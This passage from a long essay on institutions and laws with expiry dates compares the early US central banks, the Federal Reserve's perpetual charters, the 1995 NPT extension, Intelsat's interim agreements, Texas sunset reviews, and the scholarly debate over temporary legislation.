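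This might not mean that people were mobilising to defend their insurance. American public assistance offices have to offer applicants a chance to register to vote, so some of the new voters may have registered only because they were asked. Sances and Clinton's *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections* offers more direct evidence on opinion. It used nearly 300,000 survey responses and found that expansion made people 1.5 percentage points more positive about the Act and 2.2 points less likely to support repealing it. These are small effects for a programme that gave people health insurance, though in 2017 the Senate rejected a partial repeal by a single vote.

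The effect on voting may also fade. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in its Medicaid programme, so researchers could compare winners and losers who differed only by luck. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that winning raised turnout among some groups, with a rise of 3.6 percentage points in Democratic counties. But Pacific Standard's *How Medicaid Expansion Could Improve Political Participation* reports that the effects did not last into later elections.

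Medicaid beneficiaries in Tennessee failed to protect their coverage in 2005, when the state removed about 170,000 adults from the programme to save money. Phil Bredesen, the governor responsible, won re-election the following year and carried all 95 counties. We can't tell from one election how the people who lost their insurance voted, and Bredesen may have won for many other reasons. But the result is consistent with Coate and Morris's account. Although the patients had lost something valuable, most had not moved house or changed jobs to get it, so they had invested little in the programme. People on low incomes also vote less than others, and once the patients were off the rolls, they no longer had a common office or set of rules to organise around.

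Howell, Krasa and Polborn argue in *Political Conflict over Time* (2020) that a government can stop funding a project but cannot fully undo its creation, because it keeps some of the knowledge of how to run it. A successor can then restart the project without paying the full cost of founding it. In their model, once a project has been started, parties compete in elections over how much to spend on it rather than whether to start it. A politician who dislikes a project may therefore start it anyway, if voters would trust that politician more than the opponent to keep its costs down.

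## What became of institutions founded with an expiry date?

An institution founded for a fixed term ends unless someone renews it, whereas a tariff or an insurance programme continues until someone stops it. Opponents of a fixed-term institution can therefore win by waiting, and the United States lost two central banks this way. But Congress made the third one permanent, as the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did with their treaty, and the members of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, replaced a temporary agreement with a lasting one on different terms. The records of these three cases show unusually clearly who wanted to remove the expiry date and what they offered in return. Because the cases were chosen for their interest, they do not show how often such institutions are renewed.

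### Three American central banks

Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, proposed a national bank in 1790, and it opened the next year with a twenty-year charter. Private shareholders owned about 80% of it. Thomas Jefferson doubted that the Constitution allowed such a bank, and many southerners thought it would serve the financiers of the Northeast. According to *The Balance of Power* (Todd, 2012), the bank's old opponents had a majority by the time the charter came up for renewal in 1811. Commercial banks wanted the government deposits it held, and others resented its British shareholders. The renewal failed, and the bank closed that March.

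A year later the country was at war with Britain. The government printed money it could not back, state banks stopped redeeming their notes, and a banking panic followed. President James Madison, who had opposed Hamilton's bank, decided that the country needed one. In 1816 Congress approved the Second Bank of the United States, again for twenty years.

Nicholas Biddle, the Second Bank's president, applied early to renew its charter. President Andrew Jackson had been attacking the bank since his first annual message to Congress, more than six years before the charter was due to end, and Biddle feared he would be harder to move after winning a second term. Henry Clay, who wanted to be president, told Biddle that Congress would pass a renewal and that Jackson would have to sign it ahead of the 1832 election. Both houses passed the bill, the Senate narrowly. Jackson vetoed it in July and beat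 Clay by 219 electoral votes to 49. He then moved the government's accounts to state banks, and the Second Bank's share of federal deposits fell from 97% to 30% in the first quarter of 1834. Its federal charter ran out in 1836.

Expiry dates had now ended two central banks, but each time the country later created another. The first gap lasted less than six years and the second lasted 78. Panics followed in 1837, 1873, 1893 and 1907. In the last of these, the financier J. P. Morgan had to organise a private rescue, which persuaded Congress to look for something better. Todd's book comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, which has an obvious interest in the idea that the country suffers without a central bank, but nobody disputes the order of events.

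The twelve Federal Reserve Banks opened in November 1914 with twenty-year charters, which would have run out in 1934. By the mid-1920s, as Richardson and colleagues report, bankers, businessmen and politicians agreed that the system had done what its founders wanted. Growth was fast, interest rates were stable and recessions were short. They also knew that Congress had refused to recharter the First and Second Banks of the United States. To remove the uncertainty, Congress made the charters perpetual in the McFadden Act of February 1927.

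Nobody seems to have made a concession in return for this. The same Act let national banks open branches where state law allowed state banks to, and it loosened the rules for member banks of the Federal Reserve System, but these clauses addressed separate complaints. Branching caused the controversy, and scholars of the Act have concentrated on it ever since.

Richardson and colleagues add that if Congress had waited, the debate would have taken place during the Great Depression, and the Federal Reserve as we know it might not exist. This is plausible, but earlier history gives some reason to doubt it. Neither refusal came during a banking panic, and Congress founded both later central banks after one. Congress did reconsider the Federal Reserve during the Depression. In 1935 its chairman, Marriner Eccles, told reporters that its structure had failed a severe test, and Congress responded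 by giving the board in Washington more power rather than closing the system.

On the other hand, there had been no central bank to blame for the panic of 1907, and there was one to blame in the 1930s. The default also mattered. Senator Carter Glass, who had led the original Act through the House, thought centralisation had already gone too far and fought the 1935 bill. If that bill had failed, the Federal Reserve would have carried on as before, whereas a failed renewal over the same quarrel would have closed it. The perpetual charters removed the risk that a deadlock over the institution's form would end it, but they left Congress free to change that form, which it did substantially within eight years.

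Acting early also let the system's supporters choose their moment. Suppose a renewal would pass in six years out of ten, at random. A single vote on the due date would succeed 60% of the time, but supporters who could try in any of seven years would almost always find a good one, since the chance of seven bad years in a row is 0.4⁷, or about 0.2%. The real advantage is much smaller because political moods last longer than a year, and Biddle found no better moment between 1832 and 1836. But supporters can try again if an early renewal fails, because the charter is still running, while opponents have to get a repeal through Congress once a renewal passes with no new expiry date.

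### The treaty that had to decide its own length

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 with a set date for deciding its future. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article VI required the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to pursue disarmament. China and France joined only in 1992. Members review the treaty every five years. Under Article X.2, a conference after 25 years would decide, by a majority of members, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala presided over that conference in 1995. As Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) point out in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, members had to decide how long to extend the treaty, not whether to extend it.

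Fixed periods could work in very different ways. The South African diplomat Peter Goosen drew up a chart of five options for his government. His colleague du Preez describes it in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026).

| Option | What would happen at the end of a period |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There are no periods, and the treaty continues |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends |
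| Successive periods, automatic | The treaty continues unless a conference decides otherwise |
| Successive periods, with a vote | The treaty continues if members vote for another period |
| Successive periods, with conditions | Members review conditions they have set, such as progress on disarmament |

Both versions are rolling 25-year extensions on paper, but the automatic one would require a majority to end the treaty, while the one with a vote would require a majority to keep it. Delegates knew them as the "green light" and the "red light".

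Many non-nuclear states wanted the treaty extended for rolling periods because they saw renewal as their leverage. They had to give up nuclear weapons at once, while the nuclear powers only had to negotiate disarmament. Malaysia's ambassador made this case after the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, in a speech recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). He said the two largest nuclear powers had about 40,000 warheads between them, up from 38,700 in 1970, and the other three had gone from 400 to almost 1,200. He argued that rolling periods of 25 years would in effect have made the treaty permanent while giving members a legal basis to judge whether the nuclear powers had kept their side, whereas indefinite extension gave those powers carte blanche.

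The United States, its allies and Russia wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to be permanent. In *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), a record of a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam, former delegates said that the Americans mainly feared that unfriendly countries would acquire nuclear weapons. There was also a case for permanence that had nothing to do with protecting the nuclear powers, because a country that gives up nuclear weapons for good would like to know that its neighbours have done the same.

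### Canada's signatures and South Africa's principles

The Western governments were not sure they could win. In September 1994 barely half of the members came to a preparatory meeting, and the diplomats counted too few votes for indefinite extension. The governments agreed with Russia to prove that they had a majority by putting forward a resolution with many co-sponsors. A majority was 90 of the 178 members. Canada collected the signatures and submitted the text in the name of 103 countries by the deadline of 5 May 1995, and eight more signed afterwards.

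It is unclear how firm the signatures were. Du Preez says that many delegates from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, admitted in private that they had signed without instructions from home. From the delegations' statements, two advocacy groups counted between 63 and 73 in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension, and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. Du Preez thinks many of the signatories would have voted the other way in public, while Malaysia's ambassador thought a secret ballot would have changed the result. Both may be right, since non-aligned countries had to answer to their own group in a public vote but could ignore pressure from Washington in a secret one. Members never settled which kind of vote to hold.

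The White House put pressure on Mexico and Venezuela. According to Onderco and Nuti's summary, it asked Mexico's leaders to silence the head of their delegation and Venezuela's leaders to remove theirs. Each country had an alternative proposal, though neither was pursuing it very seriously.

Concessions probably did more than pressure, and the decisive ones came from South Africa, which had dismantled a small nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. In February 1995 its diplomats recommended extending the treaty for successive periods of about 15 years, each requiring a positive vote. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. But at a meeting in Pretoria in early April, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki insisted that the treaty was too important to risk. He suggested supporting indefinite extension along with a set of principles that would carry moral weight without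 putting the treaty's existence in doubt. Goosen and du Preez had to draft the principles overnight.

Some people attribute Mbeki's decision to American influence, since President Clinton and General Colin Powell had both written to Nelson Mandela in February asking for his support. Du Preez, who attended the meeting, found no evidence for this. The participants also disagree about where the principles came from. A Canadian diplomat said at Rotterdam that he and Goosen had begun working on them at a pool table in a manor house near Southampton. Abdul Minty, who had advised Nzo, said they came out of a debate within South Africa.

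Whatever their origin, the principles changed the conference. Nzo announced on its second day that South Africa would support indefinite extension, and proposed the principles as a "yardstick" for everyone's progress. The non-aligned countries had been expected to unite behind 25-year periods, but they failed to reach a common position at their own meeting the following week, partly because South Africa would not agree to one.

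The final package consisted of three decisions and a resolution. The decisions strengthened the five-yearly reviews, set out principles and objectives, and extended the NPT indefinitely. The principles and objectives included a deadline of September 1996 for finishing talks on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, but no deadline for disarmament. The resolution supported a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, quote a Canadian ambassador who described the goal as "permanence with accountability".

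Dhanapala had favoured rolling 25-year periods, according to the Rotterdam summary, but he also wanted to avoid a vote that would show the members divided. The extension decision therefore stated only that a majority supported indefinite extension. Countries that disagreed could accept that statement without supporting the extension themselves. On 11 May Dhanapala asked for objections, heard none, and declared the decisions adopted. Malaysia's ambassador then said there had been no consensus.

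The wish to avoid a vote gave some countries an advantage. Egypt's delegates knew they could not stop the extension, but they obtained the Middle East resolution by threatening to call a vote. The nuclear powers conceded less than they might have. The United States had been willing to consider a legally binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them, but nobody made it offer one, and China would not change its position on such promises. The extension was legally binding, but the principles and the stronger reviews were only politically binding, so the non-nuclear states gave up a legal right to decide again in exchange for promises the other side could later ignore.

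### Did the non-nuclear states lose their leverage?

The 1995 deadline for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave non-nuclear states little leverage while it was far away. Two of the four review conferences before 1995 failed, and nuclear arsenals grew. Their leverage increased as the date approached. The United States stopped insisting on a clause that would have let countries leave the test ban after ten years, and Britain and France dropped their demand to be able to test in exceptional circumstances. On the eve of the conference, the Security Council passed a resolution on security assurances. Dhanapala and Rydell nonetheless think the nuclear powers followed a "lowest cost strategy" and conceded little else. France and China both tested nuclear weapons shortly after the conference.

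The non-nuclear states could still win promises without the expiry date. At the 2000 review conference, a group of middle-sized powers including South Africa obtained an "unequivocal undertaking" from the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals, along with 13 practical steps. The 2010 conference agreed on 22 actions towards disarmament. Its final document, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also reaffirmed the decisions of 1995.

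Members have not agreed on a final document since. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the failures to particular disputes. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to a passage about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, which Iran refused to accept after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

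The quarrel of 2015 was over how to carry out the Middle East resolution of 1995, while the other two arose from wars. The drafting in 2026 bears more directly on the promises about disarmament. Despite their many disagreements, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the text, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The fourth revision left it out. Dhanapala had given delegates this assurance in 1995, when he said that permanence did not mean permanent inequality between those with nuclear weapons and those without. Most members did keep the passage supporting the test ban, which the United States had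 tried to delete. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, suggests that the public clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts.

The nuclear powers could refuse commitments in 2026 without putting the treaty at risk, since it continues whether or not a review succeeds. Refusing would have been more dangerous if a vote on renewal had been due, but it is hard to say how much more. Non-nuclear states rely on the treaty to restrain their neighbours, so by threatening to let it lapse they would also have been threatening their own security. Relations between the great powers have also got much worse since 2010, and a renewal date would not have prevented that. The non-nuclear states seem to have lost some leverage, but nobody can separate that loss from the effects of the wars.

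Du Preez accepts that permanence weakened their leverage, but doubts that a renewable treaty would have done better. A 25-year extension would have needed renewing at the review conference held in 2022, a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and he thinks agreement may have been impossible. His argument resembles the one about the Federal Reserve and the Depression, but it has two weaknesses. Countries seek consensus at review conferences, whereas Article X.2 required only a majority, so one or two angry countries could not have blocked a renewal. The length of the period also matters. With the 15-year periods that South African officials first proposed, the first renewal would have come in 2010, the year of the last successful conference.

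The treaty is permanent, but Article X.1 allows any member to withdraw, and North Korea had threatened to do so before 1995. Dhanapala and Rydell warned ten years after the extension that a dissatisfied majority might leave if the promises weren't kept. That hasn't happened, and the treaty has 191 members. Withdrawal is a clumsy way to apply pressure because it frightens a country's neighbours much more than it hurts the nuclear powers.

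### Intelsat's temporary agreement

The United States was well ahead in satellite communications in the early 1960s and could have built a worldwide system by itself. It wanted partners because it hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States got those partners and proposes Intelsat as a model for advanced AI.

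In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements founding Intelsat. Votes depended on each country's use of the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the Americans 60.1%, and the rules kept their share from ever falling below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without them. But 14 kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. On budgets, contracts, launches and some other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Americans no longer needed European votes. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed the satellites.

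The Europeans disliked these terms. They thought about threatening to build a rival system, but realised they did not have the technology. They accepted because the agreements committed the United States to negotiating again. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position the second time, so the Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. In exchange for agreeing to renegotiate, the Americans got speed, and control during the years when Intelsat had to choose its technology.

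The temporary form therefore helped both sides to sign. An American law led to an international organisation in only two years, even though the US government had not consulted other countries beforehand. Settling everything at once would have required the Europeans to accept a weak position for good or the Americans to give up control at the start.

The second negotiation did take place, starting with a conference in February 1969, the year the satellites began to cover every inhabited continent. Members argued through 1970 over a compromise from Japan and Australia, agreed a text in May 1971, and brought it into force in February 1973. These definitive agreements capped the American share of the vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost management of the satellites, in a transition that lasted until 1979. The agreements added an assembly in which each country had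 one vote, alongside the bodies with weighted voting. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

The Americans still kept some of what they had won early on. Without Intelsat, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a medium-altitude satellite network mainly serving rich countries. The US government wanted satellites in a much higher orbit, where they stay above the same point on the ground and work with cheaper ground stations. It got them, and the system was working worldwide well before the new terms took effect in 1973. A later vote could change who managed Intelsat much more easily than what Intelsat had already built. Forethought thinks the United States knowingly gave up long-run influence to have more at the beginning.

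The interim agreements also kept Intelsat running however long members argued, so the date only obliged them to start talks. This made the date safer than the expiry date in a bank charter, but it gave the Americans less reason to hurry. Members took more than two years to agree a text and almost two more to bring it into force.

The definitive agreements governed Intelsat for 28 years. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost telephone calls between fixed points to fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War removed much of the American interest in it. Its members privatised it in 2001.

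### Who moved, and what they paid

| | Who wanted to remove or put off the date | When | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank | Biddle and Clay | 1832, four years early | Nothing; they counted on the coming election |
| Federal Reserve Banks | Congress, with business support | 1927, seven years early | Apparently nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, its allies and Russia | 1995, on the date | Political promises and a resolution on the Middle East |
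| Intelsat | The United States | Throughout the interim period | Its majority of the votes and COMSAT's management |

In the two international cases, the countries that did best under the existing terms wanted to put off or abolish the next decision, as the theory of commitment value would predict. How much the defenders of an arrangement conceded seems to have depended on how much they needed the other parties. The supporters of the Federal Reserve had a majority and needed nobody else. The supporters of a permanent NPT probably had a majority too, but they wanted to avoid a vote, so they had to offer something to the countries that could force one. The Americans could not run a worldwide satellite system without other countries' ground stations, and they conceded the most.

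State banks also stood to gain the government's deposits if the First or Second Bank closed, so some powerful people wanted its charter to expire. Hardly any member of the NPT wanted the treaty to end. Countries that asked for a renewal vote wanted a chance to bargain, and they traded it away for less than the Americans had been prepared to offer.

The two arguments that renewal would have fallen at a bad time, in the Depression or after the invasion of Ukraine, rest on the assumption that a vote in a bad year would have been a misfortune. People do make rash decisions in a crisis, and a central bank or a treaty on nuclear weapons is most useful when things are going wrong. But a crisis also reveals faults that people can't see in good years. Congress made the Reserve Banks permanent in 1927 because the economy was booming, two and a half years before the stock market crash. In 1935, the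 chairman of the Federal Reserve was telling reporters that its structure had made the Depression worse. Congress would have known much more about central banking in 1934 than it did in 1927, whatever it decided.

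## How often do expiry clauses end a law?

Laws are a better place to look for a rate than three histories of banks and treaties, which cannot give one. Legislatures pass laws by the hundred, and many contain an expiry clause. But nobody seems to have published a general rate at which temporary laws end on schedule. Researchers have measured how common these laws are, how often bills with an expiry clause pass, and, in one country, whether most of the resulting laws have ended.

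### What researchers have counted

Gersen bases his claim that most American legislation is temporary on a historical survey rather than a count, and the laws in it ended in different ways. Nearly all the early American riot acts were temporary, and legislatures let them expire after one to three years. In 1717 Maryland passed a temporary law on the rents that landholders owed the colony's proprietor, and renewed it repeatedly until the lower house refused in 1733. Japan extended or re-enacted its temporary laws for the textile industry for twenty years. Congress gave its first bankruptcy law, in 1800, a five-year limit but repealed it after three. The next one, in 1841, had no expiry date and lasted only two years. Because permanent laws can also be short-lived, a researcher would need the repeal rate of similar permanent laws to know how much an expiry clause shortens a law's life.

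Fagan and Bilgel drew a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007–2009). Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, report that about 31% of these bills had a time limit, and that 13% of those became law, against 5% of the permanent ones. At those rates, 1,000 bills would produce about 40 temporary laws and 35 permanent ones, so slightly more than half of the laws would be temporary. This supports Gersen's view that temporary laws are common, but it is well short of the "overwhelming portion" he describes. Fagan and Bilgel followed bills only until they passed or failed, so their data don't show how many of the laws Congress later renewed.

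The best evidence on how often temporary laws expire comes from Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common assumption that such laws almost never do. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth, according to the same study. The next Knesset, which sat from 2015 to 2019, passed 100 temporary provisions among 625 laws, or 16%, according to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*.

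Both the finding and the assumption could be right, because the answer depends on whether one counts laws or expiry dates. Suppose 100 temporary laws each need renewal every year, and the legislature renews 80% of them each time. After ten years only about 11 are left, so 89% of the laws have ended. But 80% of the votes were renewals, so someone judging by individual votes would reasonably conclude that temporary laws usually survive. The Maryland rent law would be one ending in a count of laws and a series of renewals in a count of expiry dates.

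Researchers also have to decide what counts as a renewal. In 2002 Congress created a three-year programme in which the government shared insurers' losses from terrorism. In 2005 it extended the programme to a new expiry date but raised the level of losses at which the government would start to help. Researchers could count this as a renewal, or as the end of one policy and the start of a less generous one.

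### Texas

Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reviews each agency, which closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives the record so far.

| Outcome since 1977 | Number | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of agencies and programmes | 603 | 100% |
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
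| Abolished, with functions moved or merged | 54 | 9% |
| Remainder, mostly kept | about 507 | 84% |

The commission does not publish the last figure, which comes from subtraction. It counts reviews, not agencies, so an agency that survived three reviews is counted three times. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* lists most judicial and higher education agencies as exempt from review.

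Texas usually reviews each agency about every twelve years, so ending 16% of them at each review would close roughly 1.4% a year. Lewis's count of federal agencies implied a rate of nearly 2% a year or more, although Congress never adopted a general review like the one in Texas. The comparison is rough, because Lewis followed only new agencies and Texas can also close agencies outside the review process. But it doesn't suggest that an expiry date makes a Texas agency much more likely to close than an agency without one.

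Two Texas cases show how the default works. According to the Texas Comptroller, the bill to continue the Department of Transportation failed in 2009, and the legislature had to hold a short special session to keep the department going. In 2025 the legislature declined to renew the Texas Lottery Commission and let it close. Lottery tickets are still on sale, however, because the legislature moved the lottery and charitable bingo to the Department of Licensing and Regulation. It also ordered a further review of the lottery for 2028–29.

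The reviews do more to change agencies than to close them. The legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001, and the commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985. In two recent sessions, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 people and businesses, including cemetery brokers and guard dog trainers.

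According to Gersen, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1982 that such reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. The guard dog trainers' licence may be an example, though it had presumably survived for years before the review. Other states were less satisfied than Texas. Thirty-six states adopted some form of review between 1976 and 1982, but twelve had stopped by 1990, according to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite. The reasons those states gave included the cost, heavy lobbying and the small number of agencies that closed.

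### Three recent deadlines

In 2025 and 2026, three well-known American expiry dates produced three different results.

| Provision | Due to end | What Congress did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | December 2025 | Made the lower rates permanent | Taxes stayed down |
| Enhanced health insurance subsidies | December 2025 | Let them lapse | Buyers lost the extra help |
| Section 702 surveillance power | June 2026 | Failed to renew it | Collection can continue until March 2027 |

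The tax cuts and the subsidies both had millions of beneficiaries, so the existence of beneficiaries cannot explain the difference. Which party held power on the expiry date probably mattered more. Republicans had passed the tax cuts, and they controlled Congress and the presidency again in 2025. Democrats had introduced the enhanced subsidies in 2021 and extended them in 2022, but they were out of power when the subsidies expired. Senate Democrats withheld their votes on a funding bill, which shut down much of the government for 43 days, but they did not win an extension.

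Party control is not the whole explanation either, because Congress extended an earlier set of Republican tax cuts in 2010 under a Democratic president. When a tax cut expires, taxes rise at once for everyone it covered, and few politicians want to be in office when that happens.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect foreign communications without a warrant, including messages between Americans and people abroad. Congress enacted it in 2008 and had always renewed it. In June 2026 seven Republican senators voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal (Bullis, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*, 2026). Democrats had turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026). A House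 vote then failed, bringing the power close to its first lapse (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026).

The lapse did not stop the surveillance, because a special court authorises the collection for a year at a time and its existing orders run until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers seemed in no rush to restore the power. In 2015, by contrast, Congress replaced expired parts of the PATRIOT Act within days. The court orders probably made it easier to wait in 2026, since they in effect postponed the deadline by nine months.

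In late November 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress, which would have more progressive members, took office. Senator Ron Wyden, who has long argued that the government should need a warrant, opposed renewal without major reform and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting that reform. Supporters of the power are therefore trying to hold the vote at a favorable time, as supporters of the Federal Reserve did in 1927. The lapse has so far changed little about what the agencies collect, but it has strengthened the position of those who want to change the law's terms, because they can now win by preventing a vote.

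*After the sunset* argues that temporary legislation can also go on influencing what people and organisations do after it expires. For example, a factory that fitted filters to comply with a temporary pollution rule may well keep using them.

### Do expiry clauses win over opponents?

Legislators often say that an expiry clause makes a bill easier to pass because its opponents will get a second chance to stop it. The higher success rate of time-limited bills in the 110th Congress fits this idea but does not prove it. Legislators may add expiry clauses to bills that are already in trouble, which would hide some of the clauses' effect. Routine bills that always pass may also be more likely to have a time limit, which would exaggerate the effect.

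To get round this problem, Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, used the legislator's number of children, which they assumed affects whether the legislator uses an expiry clause but has no other influence on whether the bill passes. They estimated that adding an expiry clause raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60% if it has none and by about 20% if it already has one. If these are proportional increases, as Underhill and Ayres describe them, a bill with a 5% chance would rise to 8%. That rise is less than half of the gap between permanent and time-limited bills.

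The method is reliable only if the assumption about children holds. Legislators with large families may also be older, more senior or more likely to belong to one party, and each of these could affect a bill's chances directly. The estimate is therefore weaker evidence than the simple count of bills, even though it concerns a more useful question.

Underhill and Ayres tested the idea on the public. In the autumn of 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults online and showed each of them one proposed law. The laws dealt with either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, and were liberal, conservative or neutral. For example, one liberal proposal would have legalised supervised places for drug use, and one conservative proposal would have required many Medicaid recipients to work or volunteer.

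Some participants read a version with no expiry date. Others read that the law would end after five years unless Congress renewed it, or unless the health department certified that it had worked. Everyone then rated their support.

Expiry clauses made no significant difference to overall support for laws. They raised liberals' support for conservative laws but did not raise conservatives' support for liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, in which one side compromises and the other does not. They suggest that legislation could drift in a conservative direction if both sides used expiry clauses equally often and were equally good at getting their laws renewed.

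The difference between liberals and conservatives is uncertain for several reasons. The sample had 857 liberals and only 556 conservatives, so an effect among conservatives would have been harder to detect. Both topics had goals that liberals tend to care about more, and a Republican was president, which may have affected how much each side trusted the other. Underhill and Ayres had expected both sides to respond equally, and explained the difference only after seeing the results. Ordinary people may also respond differently from legislators, who have seen many temporary laws renewed.

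A more basic finding is that people thought Congress was less likely to keep a law that did not work if it had an expiry clause. They may be right, but nobody has measured how often Congress keeps such laws, with or without a clause. If Congress renews some kinds of law almost automatically, opponents who support such a law in exchange for a clause gain very little.

### The case against temporary laws

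In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions had expiry dates approaching. By 2010 an official list had 251, and 69 of them were due to end that year. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar, the strongest critic of expiry clauses, argues in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that legislators were mostly using the clauses to get round budget rules.

Congress officially counts the cost of a tax cut over a fixed number of years, usually ten, so a cut that ends early looks cheaper. The 2017 tax law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion without its expiry dates, according to an estimate that Underhill and Ayres report. Critics said a later Congress would probably renew the cuts, and it did.

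Defenders of temporary laws reply that their full cost comes out because Congress has to count it again at every renewal, while it counts the cost of a permanent law only once. Kysar answers that Congress makes its own budget rules and can change them when they are inconvenient. For example, it can measure the cost of a renewal against a forecast that already assumes the law will continue, so that renewal seems to cost nothing. Senate Republicans did this in 2025 when they made the 2017 tax cuts permanent, which is good evidence for her view.

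Kysar also thinks that temporary laws help today's majority entrench its preferences. The 2017 law shows how this could happen. If budget limits rule out a permanent tax cut, a majority can pass a temporary one and leave its successors to choose between renewing it and letting taxes rise. Gersen makes the related point that a temporary law lets the present majority decide what a later legislature must spend time on.

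She also objects that an industry relying on a temporary tax break has to keep asking for its renewal, which gives legislators repeated opportunities to demand something in return. She adds that people find it hard to plan around a law that may end. Underhill and Ayres cite research arguing that short-lived tax credits discourage the long-term investment that renewable energy needs.

### The case for them

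Four years before Kysar, Gersen had already doubted that temporary laws must lead to more lobbying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax break is worth 10 a year to an industry, which values each year's money 5% less than the previous year's. A permanent break is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200 to the industry, and a five-year one about 45. If the industry paid the full value at every renewal, it would pay 45 every five years, which adds up to the same 200 in today's terms. With a temporary break, successive legislatures share that total instead of the first one collecting it all.

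The total could still rise because more groups may start lobbying. An industry that can raise 50 but not 200 can afford the five-year break. Gersen accepts that this could be wasteful, but points out that it also lets smaller groups compete with large ones. He calls these calculations highly speculative, and the evidence to settle them does not seem to exist.

Gersen's main argument for expiry dates is that legislators know more later. They often have to act soon after a disaster, when fear is high and nobody can estimate the risk. An expiry date lets them respond without creating a permanent programme, and makes them reconsider when they are calmer and better informed. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument for the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He thought each vote would force legislators to reconsider the army in public and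 give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. The army has survived every vote, as one would expect, because most people want to keep it.

The terrorism insurance programme was Gersen's own test case, and he thought its results were mixed. He had expected witnesses to be more candid if they knew they would have to return to Congress, but he admits that this did not happen. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers told Congress that terrorism was impossible to insure, unlike other risks such as natural disasters. However, private companies had long struggled to insure natural disasters without government help, and the industry had asked for similar support with them. By the time Congress acted, more than a year after the attacks, the private market had begun to recover. The expiry date did lead Congress to reconsider the programme, and the renewed version was less generous.

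Kysar and Gersen agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. Gersen wants temporary laws to be the norm for newly recognised risks, and Kysar's presumption against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. They disagree most about ordinary legislation, particularly taxes, where legislators may choose an expiry date because of budget rules and have no intention of learning from it.

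The uncertainty that Kysar counts as a drawback also helps keep a temporary law reversible, as with Coate and Morris's tariff. But it makes the law a poor experiment, as Gersen acknowledges, because insurers who expect a programme to end in three years may not behave as they would if it were permanent. If they are sure that Congress will renew it, the experiment is more realistic, but they will have much more to lose by the time it ends.

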